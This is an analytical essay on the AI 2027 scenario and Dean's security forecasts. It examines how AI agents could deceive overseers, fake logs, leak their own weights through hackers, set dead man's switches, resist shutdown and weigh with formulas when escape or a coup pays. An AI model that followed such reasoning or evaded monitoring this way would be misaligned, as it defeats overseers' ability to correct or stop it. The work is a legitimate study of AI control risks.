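In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could still probably "pull the plug" if they tried. AI 2027 doesn't specify what the plug is. It could mean staff cutting the power by hand, or the emergency shutdown system that officials agreed on in August. Agent-5's new authority over data centres might already extend to that system. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

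By then the people who could give the order have good reasons not to. The most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can all talk to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. Losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Isolating copies of Agent-5 no longer works properly either. Some copies run on separate, extra-secure clusters because they handle classified information, but Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Agent-5 has built in subtle ways for those copies to pass useful secrets to the rest.

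### Why the agents earn trust instead of seizing machines

An AI that already has some control over its servers might be expected to use it at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain Agent-5's patience by saying that it cares much more about reliability than speed. One can write the comparison as an inequality, which is not theirs but follows their reasoning. Waiting is better when

$$p_{\text{later}} \times (1 - d) > p_{\text{now}}$$

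where $p_{\text{now}}$ is the chance that a seizure succeeds today, $p_{\text{later}}$ is the chance of gaining control by waiting (allowing for the risk that people find out in the meantime), and $d$ is the share of the prize lost through delay. If a coup would work 80% of the time today and patience raises that to 95%, waiting wins unless the delay costs more than about 16% of the prize. Agent-5 wants the resources of space, and a few years' delay costs it only a tiny fraction of those. A failed coup could cost it everything, because people still have nuclear weapons and greater physical capabilities.

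Because people trust the AI, they also help it. In 2027 they provide all the electricity, repairs and new chips that a cluster needs. In 2028 they also build Agent-5's factories, following its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. An AI that had taken the servers by force would have to compel people to help or do without them.

In the race ending, the United States and China agree in 2029 to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Under international inspection, the United States installs it on all the chips that had been running Agent-5. But the two countries' AIs designed both Consensus-1 and its hardware, and it serves those AIs. Consensus-1 waits until 2030, when its robots no longer need people, and then kills nearly everyone.

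A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, expects AIs to be less patient than those in the scenario. In a review titled *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), the researcher expects that by August 2027 several agents about as capable as Agent-3 will have tried to escape their data centres, and others will have fallen into traps or lied to their operators. These incidents would give a company the direct evidence that OpenBrain never gets, but the researcher doubts that it would help much, since only alignment researchers would care.

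The result of the inequality is also different for an AI that people suspect. Agent-5's position improves every month because people trust it more and more. In October, Agent-4 faces a vote on its own shutdown, so waiting could reduce its chances, but it still waits in the slowdown ending.

### Slowdown ending: how OpenBrain catches Agent-4

In this branch, the vote goes the other way because of public pressure and the members' own fears. The faction that wants to keep racing is still strong, so OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately. Instead, OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank that Agent-4's copies have been using to exchange thoughts directly. The half a million copies now have to message each other in English on Slack.

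The lock makes it harder for Agent-4's copies to coordinate and forces them to do so in a form that people and weaker AIs can read, but it doesn't change their goals. Agent-4 notices that people are watching more closely and mostly keeps to its assigned tasks. But it has told many lies, and the copies have to invent new ones to support them. The alignment team looks for these lies with the help of weaker models, which are fast enough to read everything on Slack, and uses the lies it finds to train a lie detector. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that AI companies already had lie detectors but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms. The new one presumably works better because it learns from lies that Agent-4 actually told.

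OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise and makes groupthink less likely. They review Agent-4's interpretability research. They also isolate frozen copies of the model from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each copy the same questions.

The copies can't communicate, but they all tell the simplest story, that the techniques are too complicated for people to understand. Each copy can guess that the others will choose it. The story fails when the researchers, who are experts in the field, ask about details. The copies have to invent these separately, so they contradict each other, whereas honest copies would give matching answers because they would be describing the same research.

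Researchers can catch lies by comparing the answers of isolated copies, without reading neuralese. Suppose a question has three equally plausible false answers, and four copies each pick one independently. The chance that all four agree is $(1/3)^3$, or about 4%, and for two such questions it falls to about 0.1%. Real copies wouldn't choose independently, though. They have nearly the same weights, so they might well invent the same lie for the same reasons, which would make a match more likely. Using copies from different weeks reduces this problem, and Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that the researchers might also make partly random changes to the weights.

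The team checks Agent-4's earlier statements with the new detector and works out what it has been hiding. It has mostly solved the problem of interpreting a network's inner workings, and people could understand its discoveries with some effort. It kept them secret so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's leaders finally accept this as sufficient reason to shut Agent-4 down. (In the authors' view, most people would have needed much less.)

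In September the researchers had only circumstantial signs. Now they have contradictory statements from Agent-4 itself.

### What replaces Agent-4

OpenBrain restarts older models, such as Agent-3, to continue the work. The AI Futures Project never says which model takes over the network's defence. By December 2027 OpenBrain's security is between SL4 and SL5, and neither it nor DeepCent can gain the upper hand in their cyberwar, so losing Agent-4 apparently doesn't leave the company open to Chinese hackers. This seems to weaken the argument that OpenBrain had to give Agent-4 the job, although AI 2027 doesn't explain how the company stays secure without it.

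The next model, Safer-1, starts from Agent-2's initial training and reasons in English instead of neuralese. The team avoids training it to make its reasoning look nice, since that would teach it to hide things. Other programs reword its reasoning as it goes, which makes it difficult to hide messages in the word choice. For large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

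Safer-1 is still misaligned, because most of its training resembles Agent-4's. However, people can generally follow its thinking, so they would soon notice any serious plot. Because of this transparency, Safer-1 makes AI research go about 20 times faster, while Agent-4 could make it go 70 times faster.

According to a footnote, the team uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because AI research has become too fast for people to keep up with unaided, and because they believe they can keep Agent-4 under control. AI 2027 doesn't explain why Agent-4 misses this opportunity to shape its replacement.

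By January 2028, hundreds of alignment researchers have used Safer-1 as a testbed to develop Safer-2, which is transparent, aligned, and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. They trained many models, read the models' thoughts to see how their goals had gone wrong, and changed the training method. Safer-2's successor, Safer-3, is better than top human experts at nearly every mental task. OpenBrain's chief executive consults it on most decisions, and the President asks for its advice on foreign policy.

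People end up relying heavily on AI in both endings. In the slowdown ending, they can read the AI's reasoning before they depend on it, while in the race ending they depend on Agent-5 without ever understanding it.

In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and sell OpenBrain most of their chips. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

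That creates a danger that a few executives and members of the security team will secretly rewrite the Spec to make the models loyal to them. The AI Futures Project gives several reasons why nobody does. One is that the models' reasoning is readable, so it would expose hidden loyalties. The full committee must also approve any change to the Spec, and every member can read the records of what anyone asks the models, except for consumers' conversations.

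### Would Agent-4 have let this happen?

MIRI's reviewer considers only the race ending realistic and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The reviewer acknowledges that the authors didn't intend the slowdown ending to be realistic, and values it as an exercise in hope.

A reader raised a more specific objection with the authors soon after publication. Agent-4 knows the techniques for detecting misalignment, so it can predict roughly when people will catch it. It also reads the company's network traffic as part of its security job, so it should see them discussing what they have found. The reader asked why Agent-4 would let them lock its shared memory without resisting.

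One AI 2027 author had already considered this objection and decided to leave the story unchanged. He answered that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get the outcome it wanted. If it were good enough, he said, the story would lead to the race ending, and the objection would become a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely. He also said the committee might make its decision out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before Agent-4 learned of it. An earlier escape or attack, while people were still gathering evidence, would have been extremely risky.

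The reader replied that doing nothing was also risky. Agent-4 could have left itself a hidden way back into the network, or let a competitor steal its weights and claimed that the theft was hard to prevent. It could also have influenced the committee, such as by leaking damaging facts about members who favoured caution. And locking the memory of half a million copies would surely take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of cybersecurity.

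The author agreed that these strategies were plausible but doubted that they were low-risk. None had come up in the project's tabletop exercises, though he acknowledged that this might be because the players lacked imagination. He called the objection the best the authors had received so far.

The answer about uneven abilities covers only part of the objection. Weakness at politics would explain why Agent-4 fails to win the vote, but not why it fails to notice preparations on a network that it monitors better than any human could. The answer about secrecy could work if the committee met in person, kept its plans off the network and used a lock that somebody had built and tested beforehand. But OpenBrain would have had to prepare for this before it gave Agent-4 the security job, and nothing in the story suggests that it did.

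### The same shutdown in a race between companies

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two main changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the government is somewhat more competent. In his comments on the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the original slowdown ending. He now thinks it would probably resist somehow, perhaps by escaping.

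In September 2027 Agent-4 sees that OpenBrain may discover it and plans for that possibility. It could copy its own weights out of the data centre, but keeps this as a last resort because an escaped copy would have little computing power and no powerful allies, and Agent-4 would have no alibi if people caught it. Chinese hackers often try to steal models, and Agent-4 is heavily involved in OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it lets their next attempt succeed. It covers the tracks so that OpenBrain never notices, and even the thieves don't know they had help.

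This is close to one of the strategies the reader had suggested. It also weakens the original argument against escape, that people would eventually notice, because a theft by someone else looks like an ordinary security failure.

The stolen copy arrives at DeepCent, where the company's own model, Deep-1, already runs most things. Deep-1 handles security, writes training code and decides which experiments to run. That last job comes close to deciding who gets the chips, so this passage describes an AI managing a company's computing more explicitly than anything in the original account of OpenBrain before the vote. Deep-1 is also misaligned. It gets around DeepCent's monitoring, talks to the copies of Agent-4 and allies with them.

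OpenBrain locks the shared memory in October, as in the original, but the lock now has less effect on the outcome. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. Officials isolate several copies of each, give them the full records of both models' memories and outputs, and let them run hundreds of tests over a week. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has already altered its logs to remove the clearest evidence against it, including evidence of its part in the theft, and it points out anything that looks suspicious in Elara-3's record. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

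The tampering shows why RAND wanted hardware protection for monitoring logs. In the original slowdown ending, the researchers catch Agent-4 by comparing its new answers with its old statements. That method fails if the AI can edit the record of what it said, and an AI responsible for cybersecurity is well placed to do so.

The government decides it can't keep running an AI that is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy of Agent-4. OpenBrain shuts down the copies on its own machines, but Agent-4 survives in China. DeepCent later freezes its copies too, but before it finishes, Agent-4 sends its weights to a handful of cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world. On 5 November it publishes them widely enough that nobody can remove them all, and more than a dozen governments begin using Agent-4.

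The AIs agree to divide the resources of space. China's AI gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. To enforce the public part of the deal, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips. They can still do this because they have physical access to the data centres, but the shutdown causes severe economic damage. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things happen often in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises.

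## The authors' forecast that an AI could seize its own servers

According to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 could probably take root control of some of its own servers by October 2027. The claim comes from *Security Forecast*, where Dean estimates an AI's chances of success if it tried to seize the machines it runs on or copy itself out of the data centre. He starts from a poll of about ten security professionals and a projection of how quickly AIs will improve at hacking, then lowers the estimates because he expects the companies' defences to improve too.

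### What counts as losing control

Dean estimates the chances of partial subversion, full subversion and self-exfiltration, which differ mainly in what people could still do afterwards. In partial subversion, people can stop the AI's unmonitored work only by shutting the machines down, and in full subversion only by physically altering the equipment. In self-exfiltration, the AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay, so cutting the power to the original data centre doesn't stop the copy.

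In his summary, Dean's wording of partial subversion includes cases where people don't know about the unmonitored work, while his detailed section mentions only cases where they can't regain control. A small incident, such as a hidden job that an operator could stop in seconds if she knew about it, therefore counts only under the summary's wording.

Many of these ideas appear earlier in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a 2024 post by Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping control of AIs that may be scheming. He defines a rogue deployment as a running copy of a model to which the company's safety measures don't apply. The copy can run in the company's own data centre, or elsewhere after an escape or theft.

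Shlegeris worries about rogue deployments because starting one is much easier than causing a catastrophe. An AI that isn't vastly smarter than people would have to take many steps to gain dangerous amounts of power, and each step gives a monitor another chance to catch it. Starting an unmonitored copy might take very few steps, especially if the AI already works with the model's weights and has access to chips. No monitor would see what the copy did next, so even with ten chips for one hour, it could take thousands of steps in search of a more lasting foothold.

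He also thinks that rogue deployments inside the data centre might be much harder to prevent than theft of the weights. A limit on outgoing data can expose a theft, but not a copy that stays inside. But the company knows where the data centre is and can shut the whole site down, or destroy it if necessary, at great expense.

### The estimates

Dean gives a probability of success for the best model that each company has at the time.

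| Company | Outcome | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Partial subversion | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| OpenBrain | Full subversion | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| OpenBrain | Self-exfiltration | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| DeepCent | Partial subversion | Under 1% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| DeepCent | Full subversion | Under 1% | 2% | 4% | 20% |
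| DeepCent | Self-exfiltration | Under 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

For OpenBrain, partial subversion goes from very unlikely to likely within a year, with most of the rise after August. DeepCent's AIs are worse at hacking, so they are less likely to succeed by the end of the year.

An AI that fully subverts a cluster has also partially subverted it, so dividing the probability of full subversion by the probability of partial subversion gives the chance that partial control extends to the whole cluster. For OpenBrain, this chance is 60% in April, 33% in August and 63% in December. Dean doesn't explain the August dip, which may reflect rough guesses.

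### From a poll to October 2027

Dean starts from a session that FAR.Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, held on Zoom on 23 January 2025. Participants imagined an AI running automated research in an SL4 data centre, one that can withstand standard operations by leading state agencies. They estimated how long a hacking horizon the AI would need to find flaws in its own server and take root control. They also estimated the horizon it would need to copy itself out of the data centre despite the protections.

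The answers came to 271 days for root control and 303 days for self-exfiltration. The AI would therefore have to complete half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team most of a year, at equal or lower cost. Dean treats both answers as about one year, or about 3,000 hours. He seems to be counting eight-hour days, since 365 of those make 2,920 hours.

He then needs the date on which OpenBrain's best AI reaches 3,000 hours. His own projection gives a horizon of 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours in December. If the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate between those months, it reaches $H$ hours after

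$$t = 4 \times \frac{\ln(H/400)}{\ln(200{,}000/400)} \text{ months}$$

For $H = 3{,}000$ this gives

$$t = 4 \times \frac{2.01}{6.21} \approx 1.3 \text{ months}$$

OpenBrain reaches that point in late September if Dean's figures describe the middle of each month, or around 10 October if they describe the end. Both dates roughly match Dean's "around October 2027". The same method puts DeepCent, whose horizon grows from 100 to 4,000 hours over those months, at early December, which also matches.

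The conversion from days to hours is less certain. Someone who answered "271 days" may have meant 24-hour calendar days. The question measured difficulty by how long teams take to solve competition-style problems, and hacking competitions often run around the clock. The table shows how each reading changes the date, treating Dean's figures as mid-month values.

| Reading of the poll | Horizon needed | Date for OpenBrain |
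|---|---|---|
| 271 days of 8 hours | 2,170 hours | 17 September |
| Dean's rounded year | 3,000 hours | 24 September |
| 271 days of 24 hours | 6,500 hours | 9 October |
| 303 days of 24 hours | 7,300 hours | 11 October |

The longest and shortest of these readings give dates less than four weeks apart, because Dean's projected horizon doubles about every two weeks that autumn. Doubling the threshold therefore delays the date by only about two weeks. The choice of reading would matter a good deal if growth were slower. It already matters for DeepCent, whose 4,000 hours in December would pass a threshold of 3,000 hours but not one of 6,500.

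### How much the poll can support

The research behind the forecast that an AI could seize its own servers is thin, although Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, credits the supplements with turning the scenario from a "cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

Dean lists the January poll as having ten participants and a 90% response rate. An earlier FAR.Labs poll, from November 2024, had 30 participants and the same response rate, and its results add up to 27 answers. If the January rate was calculated the same way, about nine people answered. The only published results are those in Dean's supplement. In his appendix, he gives one number per question without saying whether it is a mean or a median.

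With so few answers, the mean could be far from the typical answer. If nine people had said 100 days and a tenth had said 1,811, the mean would be 271 days, even though nine of the ten thought a much weaker AI could seize its own servers. Using 100 eight-hour days as the threshold would move the forecast date to the end of August.

The participants also had to imagine most of what they were judging. In January 2025, no AI had a hacking horizon anywhere near a year, and there was no SL4 data centre at a leading AI startup to use as an example, since Dean rates the security of those companies' weights at level 2 in December 2024. RAND's experts had already disagreed a good deal about what the higher levels could withstand, so a wide spread of answers would be unsurprising. Expert judgement can still be useful here, but readers need to know whose it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also relied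 on expert opinion, and their appendix describes how they collected it and what kinds of expertise their participants had.

The poll question also doesn't quite match the outcome Dean estimates. An AI could have root control of one server while people know about it and can take the server back, which wouldn't be partial subversion. It might also manage partial subversion without root control. Shlegeris points out that if an AI's normal work lets it start jobs on a large set of chips, it may be able to run an unmonitored copy of itself without breaking into anything. These two mismatches push the estimate in opposite directions. The poll had no question about full subversion, so the figures for it are Dean's own judgement.

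### Where the 200,000 hours come from

Dean bases the early part of his projection on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional hacking competitions. In each, the contestant must break into a deliberately flawed system and find a hidden piece of text. The fastest human teams took from two minutes to 25 hours per problem. Dean fits a curve to AI models' scores and projects that OpenBrain's best model will solve all 40 by December 2026.

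For December 2026, Dean counts a perfect score as a five-hour horizon rather than a 25-hour one. Competition problems always have a solution, but a real attacker may have to try several approaches before one works. Dean assumes about five attempts of equal length, so he divides 25 hours by five.

After that, the benchmark can't measure further improvement, because an AI can't score above 100%. Dean continues the curve by assuming that hacking ability rises with the speed of AI research, which he measures with a multiplier. A multiplier of 25 means that the AIs' help makes research progress 25 times as fast.

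| Month | Research multiplier at OpenBrain | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | 5 | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | 25 | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200,000 hours |

He doesn't publish a formula for this step, but a simple one fits the four rows well:

$$H \approx 5 \times \left(\frac{M}{2}\right)^{1.7}$$

Here $M$ is the research multiplier and $H$ is the horizon in hours. The formula gives about 24, 370 and 194,000 hours for the last three rows.

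The forecast of subversion therefore depends largely on the forecast of research speed. Under this formula, a 3,000-hour horizon requires a multiplier of roughly 85. If research at OpenBrain never went more than 25 times as fast as it would without AIs, the horizon would stay at about 400 hours, less than a seventh of the poll's figure. Someone who doubts that research will speed up a thousandfold by December 2027 has little reason to accept the 80% figure for that month, whatever they think of the poll.

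Skill at AI research and skill at hacking are probably somewhat related, since both involve writing code and carrying out long projects. But an AI researcher who wants a better training method can usually find some improvement by running more experiments. A hacker depends on somebody having made a mistake, and a well-built server that defenders keep patching may not have many left. Dean tentatively expects that during 2028 the cyberwar between America and China will approach a limit that favours the defenders. The same patches would also hinder an AI attacking from inside the data centre, unless that AI was writing the patches.

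By December the horizon is 200,000 hours, which is a century of work for the five-person team at 2,000 working hours a year. Nobody could test that figure with tasks that long, so it is best read as "far beyond the threshold".

### Lowering the odds for better security

The poll assumed an SL4 data centre, but Dean expects both companies to reach SL5 for their weights by December 2027, so he adjusts his estimates downwards. In his one worked example, DeepCent's December horizon of 4,000 hours would imply a 50% chance of self-exfiltration, which he cuts to 10% because of the stronger security. The example shows that he treats the poll's threshold as roughly the point where an AI has even odds of success. He leaves DeepCent's chance of partial subversion at 50%, perhaps because measures that stop weights from leaving a data centre do less to prevent subversion inside it.

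The adjustment does not fully explain Dean's forecasts. For August, he gives partial subversion a 30% chance and self-exfiltration only 4%, though OpenBrain is still at level 4, the level the poll's participants had in mind. They thought self-exfiltration required a horizon only 12% longer than root control did, and at Dean's rate of growth OpenBrain's AI would close that gap in about two days, so the poll does not support such a large difference.

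There is still a good argument for the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that another theft like that of Agent-2 would take more than three months under OpenBrain's new limits on outside connections. An AI trying to copy itself out would face the same limits, and its weights are still large, though Dean expects them to shrink from 10 terabytes in April to 5 in December. Shlegeris also expects simple measures to work well against this kind of escape, but he thinks it is harder to rule out an unmonitored copy inside the data centre. However, a slow transfer mainly gives defenders time to notice it, and in the story copies of Agent-4 do the monitoring.

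The December figures also depend on the companies reaching level 5 on time. Participants in the January poll gave a 41.5% chance that Stargate, the large American data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet that standard before 2028. Dean's estimate is higher because he expects rapid AI progress and government help. In the November poll, 15 of 27 people disagreed that a top-priority government effort with more than $100 billion could secure an entire AI project to that level in under six months, while Dean allows about twelve. As a rough illustration, if DeepCent has even odds of reaching level 5 by December, averaging Dean's 10% and 50% gives a 30% chance of self-exfiltration, three times his published figure.

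### The advantage of being inside

Dean keeps the risk well above zero even under level 5 security, because an AI that works on a company's network every day already knows a lot about it, whereas a foreign intelligence agency may spend months learning how it fits together. The AI may also come across mistakes in how people have set up the defences, including some that don't show in the design on paper and that only someone working with the system would see.

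Dean also points out that an AI that writes much of the security code could plant hidden back doors. More protection would then not necessarily make the servers safer, since each new layer could contain another back door. The official security level could also be wrong, because the people assigning it would not know about the back doors.

This argument applies even more strongly to Agent-4 than to the AI in the poll. Participants considered an AI that does research and experiments, but Agent-4 also attacks the network to find its weak points and repairs them. Because its assigned work already includes much of the search for flaws, Agent-4 might need a shorter horizon than 271 days.

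Agent-3's code review and the remaining human approvals give OpenBrain some protection against this. Shlegeris suggests that defences against disloyal employees and outside hackers might mostly be enough against scheming AIs of about human ability. That is encouraging for the earlier agents, but less so for Agent-4, which is superhuman at hacking.

### Succeeding and trying

All of Dean's percentages are probabilities that an attempt would succeed. They don't include the probability that an AI makes one. To get the chance that an AI actually seizes its servers, one has to multiply:

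$$P(\text{seizure}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success if it tries})$$

Dean doesn't estimate how likely OpenBrain's best AI would be to try this in December 2027. If the chance were 25%, a figure used here only for illustration, Dean's 80% would imply a 20% chance of partial subversion.

In August, OpenBrain's best model in the story is still Agent-3, or at most an unfinished Agent-4. AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as misaligned but not scheming against the company, so the 30% figure for that month is an estimate of the model's ability and gives almost no information about what it will do. The percentages also leave out other ways an unmonitored copy might start running, which Shlegeris says include employees skipping the safety steps and hackers breaking in and running the model on the company's own servers.

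Dean doesn't specify whether each figure covers a single attempt or everything an AI might try that month. He also doesn't estimate how often anyone would notice a failed attempt. An AI that could fail unnoticed and try again would be much more likely to succeed than one with a single chance, even if every attempt had the same odds.

### Whether the story fits the forecast

AI 2027 and the forecast overlap in October and November 2027, but Dean's table skips those two months. Readers can estimate the missing values by assuming that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) change at a steady rate between August and December.

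| OpenBrain | October 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 57% | 70% |
| Full subversion | 25% | 37% |
| Self-exfiltration | 12% | 19% |

These figures are interpolations, not Dean's own. The 57% for October is consistent with Kokotajlo and Lifland's statement that Agent-4 could more likely than not take over some of its servers. They add that Agent-4 can by then replace a team of 200 top hackers on month-long tasks. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's AI replaces 10 such experts in August and 6,000 in December. Steady exponential growth between those numbers reaches 200 around 11 October.

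Under the conversion Dean uses, 200 experts correspond to a horizon of 8,000 hours, which is above the poll's threshold however one counts the days. But a hacking horizon requires success on half of the tasks, while the comparison with human experts requires success on 95%. Dean's conversion doesn't allow for this higher standard, so the figure of 200 experts may be too high. The story's research speed also suggests a lower ability. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 can make research 70 times as fast, which corresponds to a horizon of just over 2,000 hours by the formula above.

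The race ending's footnote about November states that the data centre "hasn't yet been compromised". This is consistent with a 70% chance of partial subversion, because that percentage is a forecast of what would happen if the AI tried.

Agent-5's decision not to show people faked code also makes sense given the interpolated figures. To fool everyone who reads the code, Agent-5 would probably need something closer to full subversion than to control of a few servers. By those figures, an attempt at full subversion in November would be more likely to fail than succeed.

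According to AI 2027, people could probably still "pull the plug" in December, while Dean gives full subversion a 50% chance of success. These claims are also consistent, because Agent-5 hasn't tried it, and even if it had succeeded, people could still physically stop the machines if they reached them in time.

Dean's figures make it harder to explain why Agent-4 stays put in the slowdown ending. When OpenBrain moves to shut it down, Agent-4 has perhaps a 12% to 19% chance of getting a copy out. Those odds might deter an AI that people trust, but not one about to be switched off.

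The poll's estimates may also leave out the AI's easiest way to escape, because the poll was about an AI that gets past the protections by itself. In the AI Futures Project's later version of the story, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, so it doesn't have to transfer them itself.

The race ending, by contrast, hardly depends on the forecast. Even if Dean's estimates were all far too high and no AI could break into a well-defended server in 2027, Agent-5 could still have gained control through the permissions people gave it.

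## Objections to the handover and the authors' replies

*My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik Buterin, 2025) points out that most criticism of the scenario is about its dates. But the handover could fail even if AI advanced as fast as the authors expect. OpenBrain might refuse to let Agent-4 guard its network, or Agent-4 might escape instead of waiting. Its copies and its successor might not cooperate with it. Defenders might keep up with the leading AI, or OpenBrain's security might be so weak that the story changes course well before September 2027. The authors have answered some of these objections, and sympathetic readers have answered others.

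### Giving the network to a suspect

By September 2027, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 to guard its network while the company's safety team gathers evidence against the model. A critic who published a long rebuttal of the scenario in August 2025 thinks alignment methods are too poor for this kind of reliance. The critic compares them to a parachute that may not open, which you should use if you are already falling but shouldn't choose to jump with. The critic adds that companies confuse a model that is good enough to sell with one that is good enough to trust with your life.

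OpenBrain could use Agent-4 for security without letting it alter the network it guards. Security teams commonly separate duties so that nobody can both make a sensitive change and approve it. Agent-4 could search for flaws and report them, while Agent-3 wrote the patches and people approved them. Agent-4 could still choose not to report a flaw.

The authors expect OpenBrain to do otherwise because of competition, infiltration and cost. DeepCent is two months behind, so nobody welcomes an approval step that slows research. People are also a doubtful alternative to AI because Kokotajlo and Lifland place several spies inside the project, many of them coerced because they have family in China. On cost, they write that it is hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent AI to monitor Agent-5.

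Saving computing power is a weak reason to have Agent-4 guard the network instead of Agent-3. Suppose, for illustration, that Agent-4 needs 1% of OpenBrain's computing power for this work and Agent-3 would need twice as much. Keeping Agent-3 in the job would then use another 1% of the company's computing power.

Agent-3's lack of skill is a better reason to replace it. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's best AI has a hacking horizon of 400 hours in August, when that AI is still Agent-3, and DeepCent's best has 100. DeepCent's horizon then grows to 4,000 hours by December. If it grows at a steady rate, it reaches 400 hours after

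$$4 \times \frac{\ln(400/100)}{\ln(4{,}000/100)} \approx 1.5 \text{ months}$$

or around the end of September. By this reckoning, which is not Dean's own, an Agent-3 that stopped improving would outclass DeepCent's hackers for about six weeks, and by December its horizon would be a tenth of theirs. Going back to the older model would buy OpenBrain some time but not much. Separating duties would hold up better, because OpenBrain would still benefit from Agent-4's skill at finding flaws.

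The objection works well as advice to a company but is less convincing as a prediction of what a company would do. Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's review but speaks only for himself in it, expects leaders to fool themselves easily. He thinks the models will sometimes act badly and at other times be extremely cooperative, so leaders will compare them to human employees and try to manage them better. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 depicts a government captured by corporate lobbyists, not what he thinks a competent government would do.

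An interview with Vice President JD Vance, who had read AI 2027, also gives a little real evidence about how politicians would reason. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. One interview can't show how a committee would vote, but OpenBrain's leaders make the same argument about China in October 2027 of the scenario.

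The critic with the parachute thinks this argument rests on a false premise, because China's government isn't especially worried about AI. The critic also thinks the story of an arms race suits OpenAI because it justifies public money and light regulation. The critic doesn't accuse Kokotajlo of writing on OpenAI's behalf, but thinks he absorbed its outlook while he worked there. A reader defending the scenario replied that China is already a powerful rival, and another pointed out that Washington had been competing with China for over a decade before AI 2027 appeared. The origin of Kokotajlo's view doesn't determine whether it is true, but if the critic is right about China, OpenBrain faces less danger of infiltration and could use a less capable guard that it trusts more.

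Public anger might also stop the handover. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media Reactions Criticism* reports that Philip, host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thinks AI 2027 underestimates how much people would dislike autonomous hacker AIs. The authors stand by their claim that the public response would be limited. Even a strong response would probably come too late to keep Agent-4 away from the network, because the public hears about its misalignment only after the October leak.

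The same critic questioned whether AI agents would be much use for running a cluster, because researchers can already queue as many experiments as they like and a line of code can stop one that has failed. The scenario's defender pointed to the authors' supplement on research speed, in which AI coders keep track of experiments and stop unpromising ones instead of letting them run overnight. He called this a real disagreement that he didn't know how to resolve.

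Both are partly right. A simple rule can stop a run that has crashed, but deciding that a healthy run will yield nothing new takes research judgement. But an AI could advise on this without having permission to start, stop or reassign jobs. Waiting for people to approve its suggestions might slow OpenBrain somewhat, but the company would keep control of who uses the chips.

### Staying or escaping

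The authors think Agent-4 would stay in its data centre, because people would eventually notice an escape and the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. Harms disagrees. He expects an AI like Agent-4 to have read AI 2027 and to know that a committee might shut it down. He thinks it would take root control of its own machines, copy itself elsewhere and set up dead man's switches that go off automatically if its owners try to turn it off. If a scandal led to a shutdown anyway, he expects it to campaign for legal personhood. He thinks some governments, perhaps those of India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, would happily host it in return for help with their economies and international standing.

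Kokotajlo and Lifland use the example of Hernán Cortés to explain why the story's defence officials fear that last danger. Cortés escaped from the Aztec capital, allied himself with rival cities and returned to destroy it. But the authors don't expect Agent-4 to try the same thing.

The critic from August 2025 objects more broadly that Agent-4 does strangely little for a collection of superhuman minds with good network access, and suspects that the authors imagined a threat that acts about as slowly as a bureaucracy. Agent-4 interferes with a training run when it could earn money, bribe OpenBrain's leaders or have them replaced, hide messages for its successors, or offer itself to another company on better terms.

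The scenario's defender replied that Agent-4 isn't idle, because it is working out how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. If it succeeds, Agent-5 will win over everyone who is worried. This explains why Agent-4 wants to stay at OpenBrain, but not why it has no copy anywhere else, since software can copy itself without leaving. An outside copy would give Agent-4 a fallback if its plan failed, and the main drawback is the risk that people catch Agent-4 making it.

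A simple model, which is not the authors', shows when that insurance is worth buying. Let $s$ be the chance that people shut Agent-4 down even if it behaves, and $x$ the chance that an attempt to copy itself out succeeds without anyone noticing. If the attempt fails, it causes a shutdown with probability $f$. Let $r$ be what an outside copy is worth once the copies inside are gone, on a scale where staying trusted is worth 1. An attempt then pays when

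$$s > \frac{(1-x)f}{(1-x)f + xr}$$

In the table, 12% is the chance of self-exfiltration in October 2027 that follows from Dean's figures. The other inputs are invented.

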